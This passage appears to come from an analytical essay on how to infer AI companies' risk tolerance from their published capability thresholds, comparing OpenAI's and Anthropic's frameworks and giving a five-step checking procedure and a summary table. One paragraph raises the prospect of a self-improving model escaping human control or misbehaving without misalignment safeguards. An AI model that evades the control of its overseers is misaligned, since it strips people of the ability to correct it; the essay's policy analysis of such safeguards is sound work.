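An analyst who infers a company's risk tolerance from its capability thresholds has to ask who a model helps, how likely an attack is and how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Companies can avoid these questions as long as their policies refer only to "acceptable" risk. Even a bad estimate is useful if the company has to disclose a previously unpublished belief, cost or value to correct it.

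The method works best when it compares two hazards within one company. In its main table of thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level only for cyberattack, though it also says that AI self-improvement could create new challenges for human control. By that table, a model that reached High for self-improvement alone would need security controls but not safeguards against its own misbehavior. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thezvi notes this mismatch and tentatively argues that such a model should trigger misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses it internally.

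OpenAI might have a good explanation, perhaps that a model at High would still be unable to act alone for long. But finding the mismatch doesn't require a figure for deaths or a comparison with Anthropic. OpenAI could answer the criticism by explaining its reasoning or changing the table.

### Whether there is a stable tolerance to find

The most serious objection is that a company may have no risk tolerance apart from the decisions its leaders happen to make. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, because the internal safety bodies probably wouldn't object successfully. If so, the company's capability thresholds may have little influence on its decisions.

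A company's risk tolerance could be unstable even if its leaders are sincere. Suppose three executives vote on each release. One accepts an expected loss of up to $10 million a year, another accepts $50 million and the third accepts $500 million. A majority will approve any model with an expected annual loss of up to $50 million. If the most cautious executive leaves and the replacement accepts $200 million, the company's tolerance quadruples to $200 million, although nobody changed their mind and the framework stayed the same.

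The limit doesn't have to be permanent for the method to work, but it has to last long enough for an estimate to be useful. An analyst should still date any estimate and expect the company's tolerance to change with its leaders, competitors and products. In November 2026, Anthropic was already considering another update to its policy, according to UA.News.

### A short checking procedure

Before attributing a difference to tolerance, an analyst can work through five steps:

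1. Confirm that both texts are in force, and compare each threshold together with the response it triggers.
2. Set aside wording that one company copied from another or that a law required.
3. Check whether any model that reaches one threshold must also reach the other. If not, find a test that both companies' models have taken.
4. Look at how each company has applied its threshold to real models, and on how much evidence.
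5. Calculate how far apart the companies' beliefs or costs would have to be if their tolerances were equal.

Different beliefs about risk can often explain an apparent difference in tolerance. For known biological weapons, a threefold disagreement about how likely attacks are could explain the whole difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording, and forecasters disagree by much more than that. But if the companies' beliefs would have to differ by a factor of 10,000, a real difference in tolerance would be a much better explanation.

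The table applies these checks to some common comparisons.

| Comparison | Can an analyst make it? | Reason or evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which threshold comes first, when reaching one entails reaching the other | Yes, for the texts | The order doesn't depend on how likely an attack is |
| Whether a company now promises more safeguards at an unchanged threshold | Yes | The two versions show it, though not why |
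| Whether a company's rules for two hazards fit its own account of the dangers | Yes | The company can explain or correct a mismatch |
| Which company has the lower trigger point | With outside evidence | Results from the same test for both companies' models |
| Which company accepts more residual risk | With outside evidence | Independent tests of safeguards, and audits of who has access |
| Why a company revised a threshold | With outside evidence | Its estimates of risk and cost before and after |
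| How many deaths a company accepts, from its wording alone | No | Almost any number fits the same threshold |
| Unlimited tolerance, from a missing threshold | No | The company may restrict its models without a written rule |
| Equal tolerance, from similar wording | No | The companies may have copied each other or hold different beliefs |
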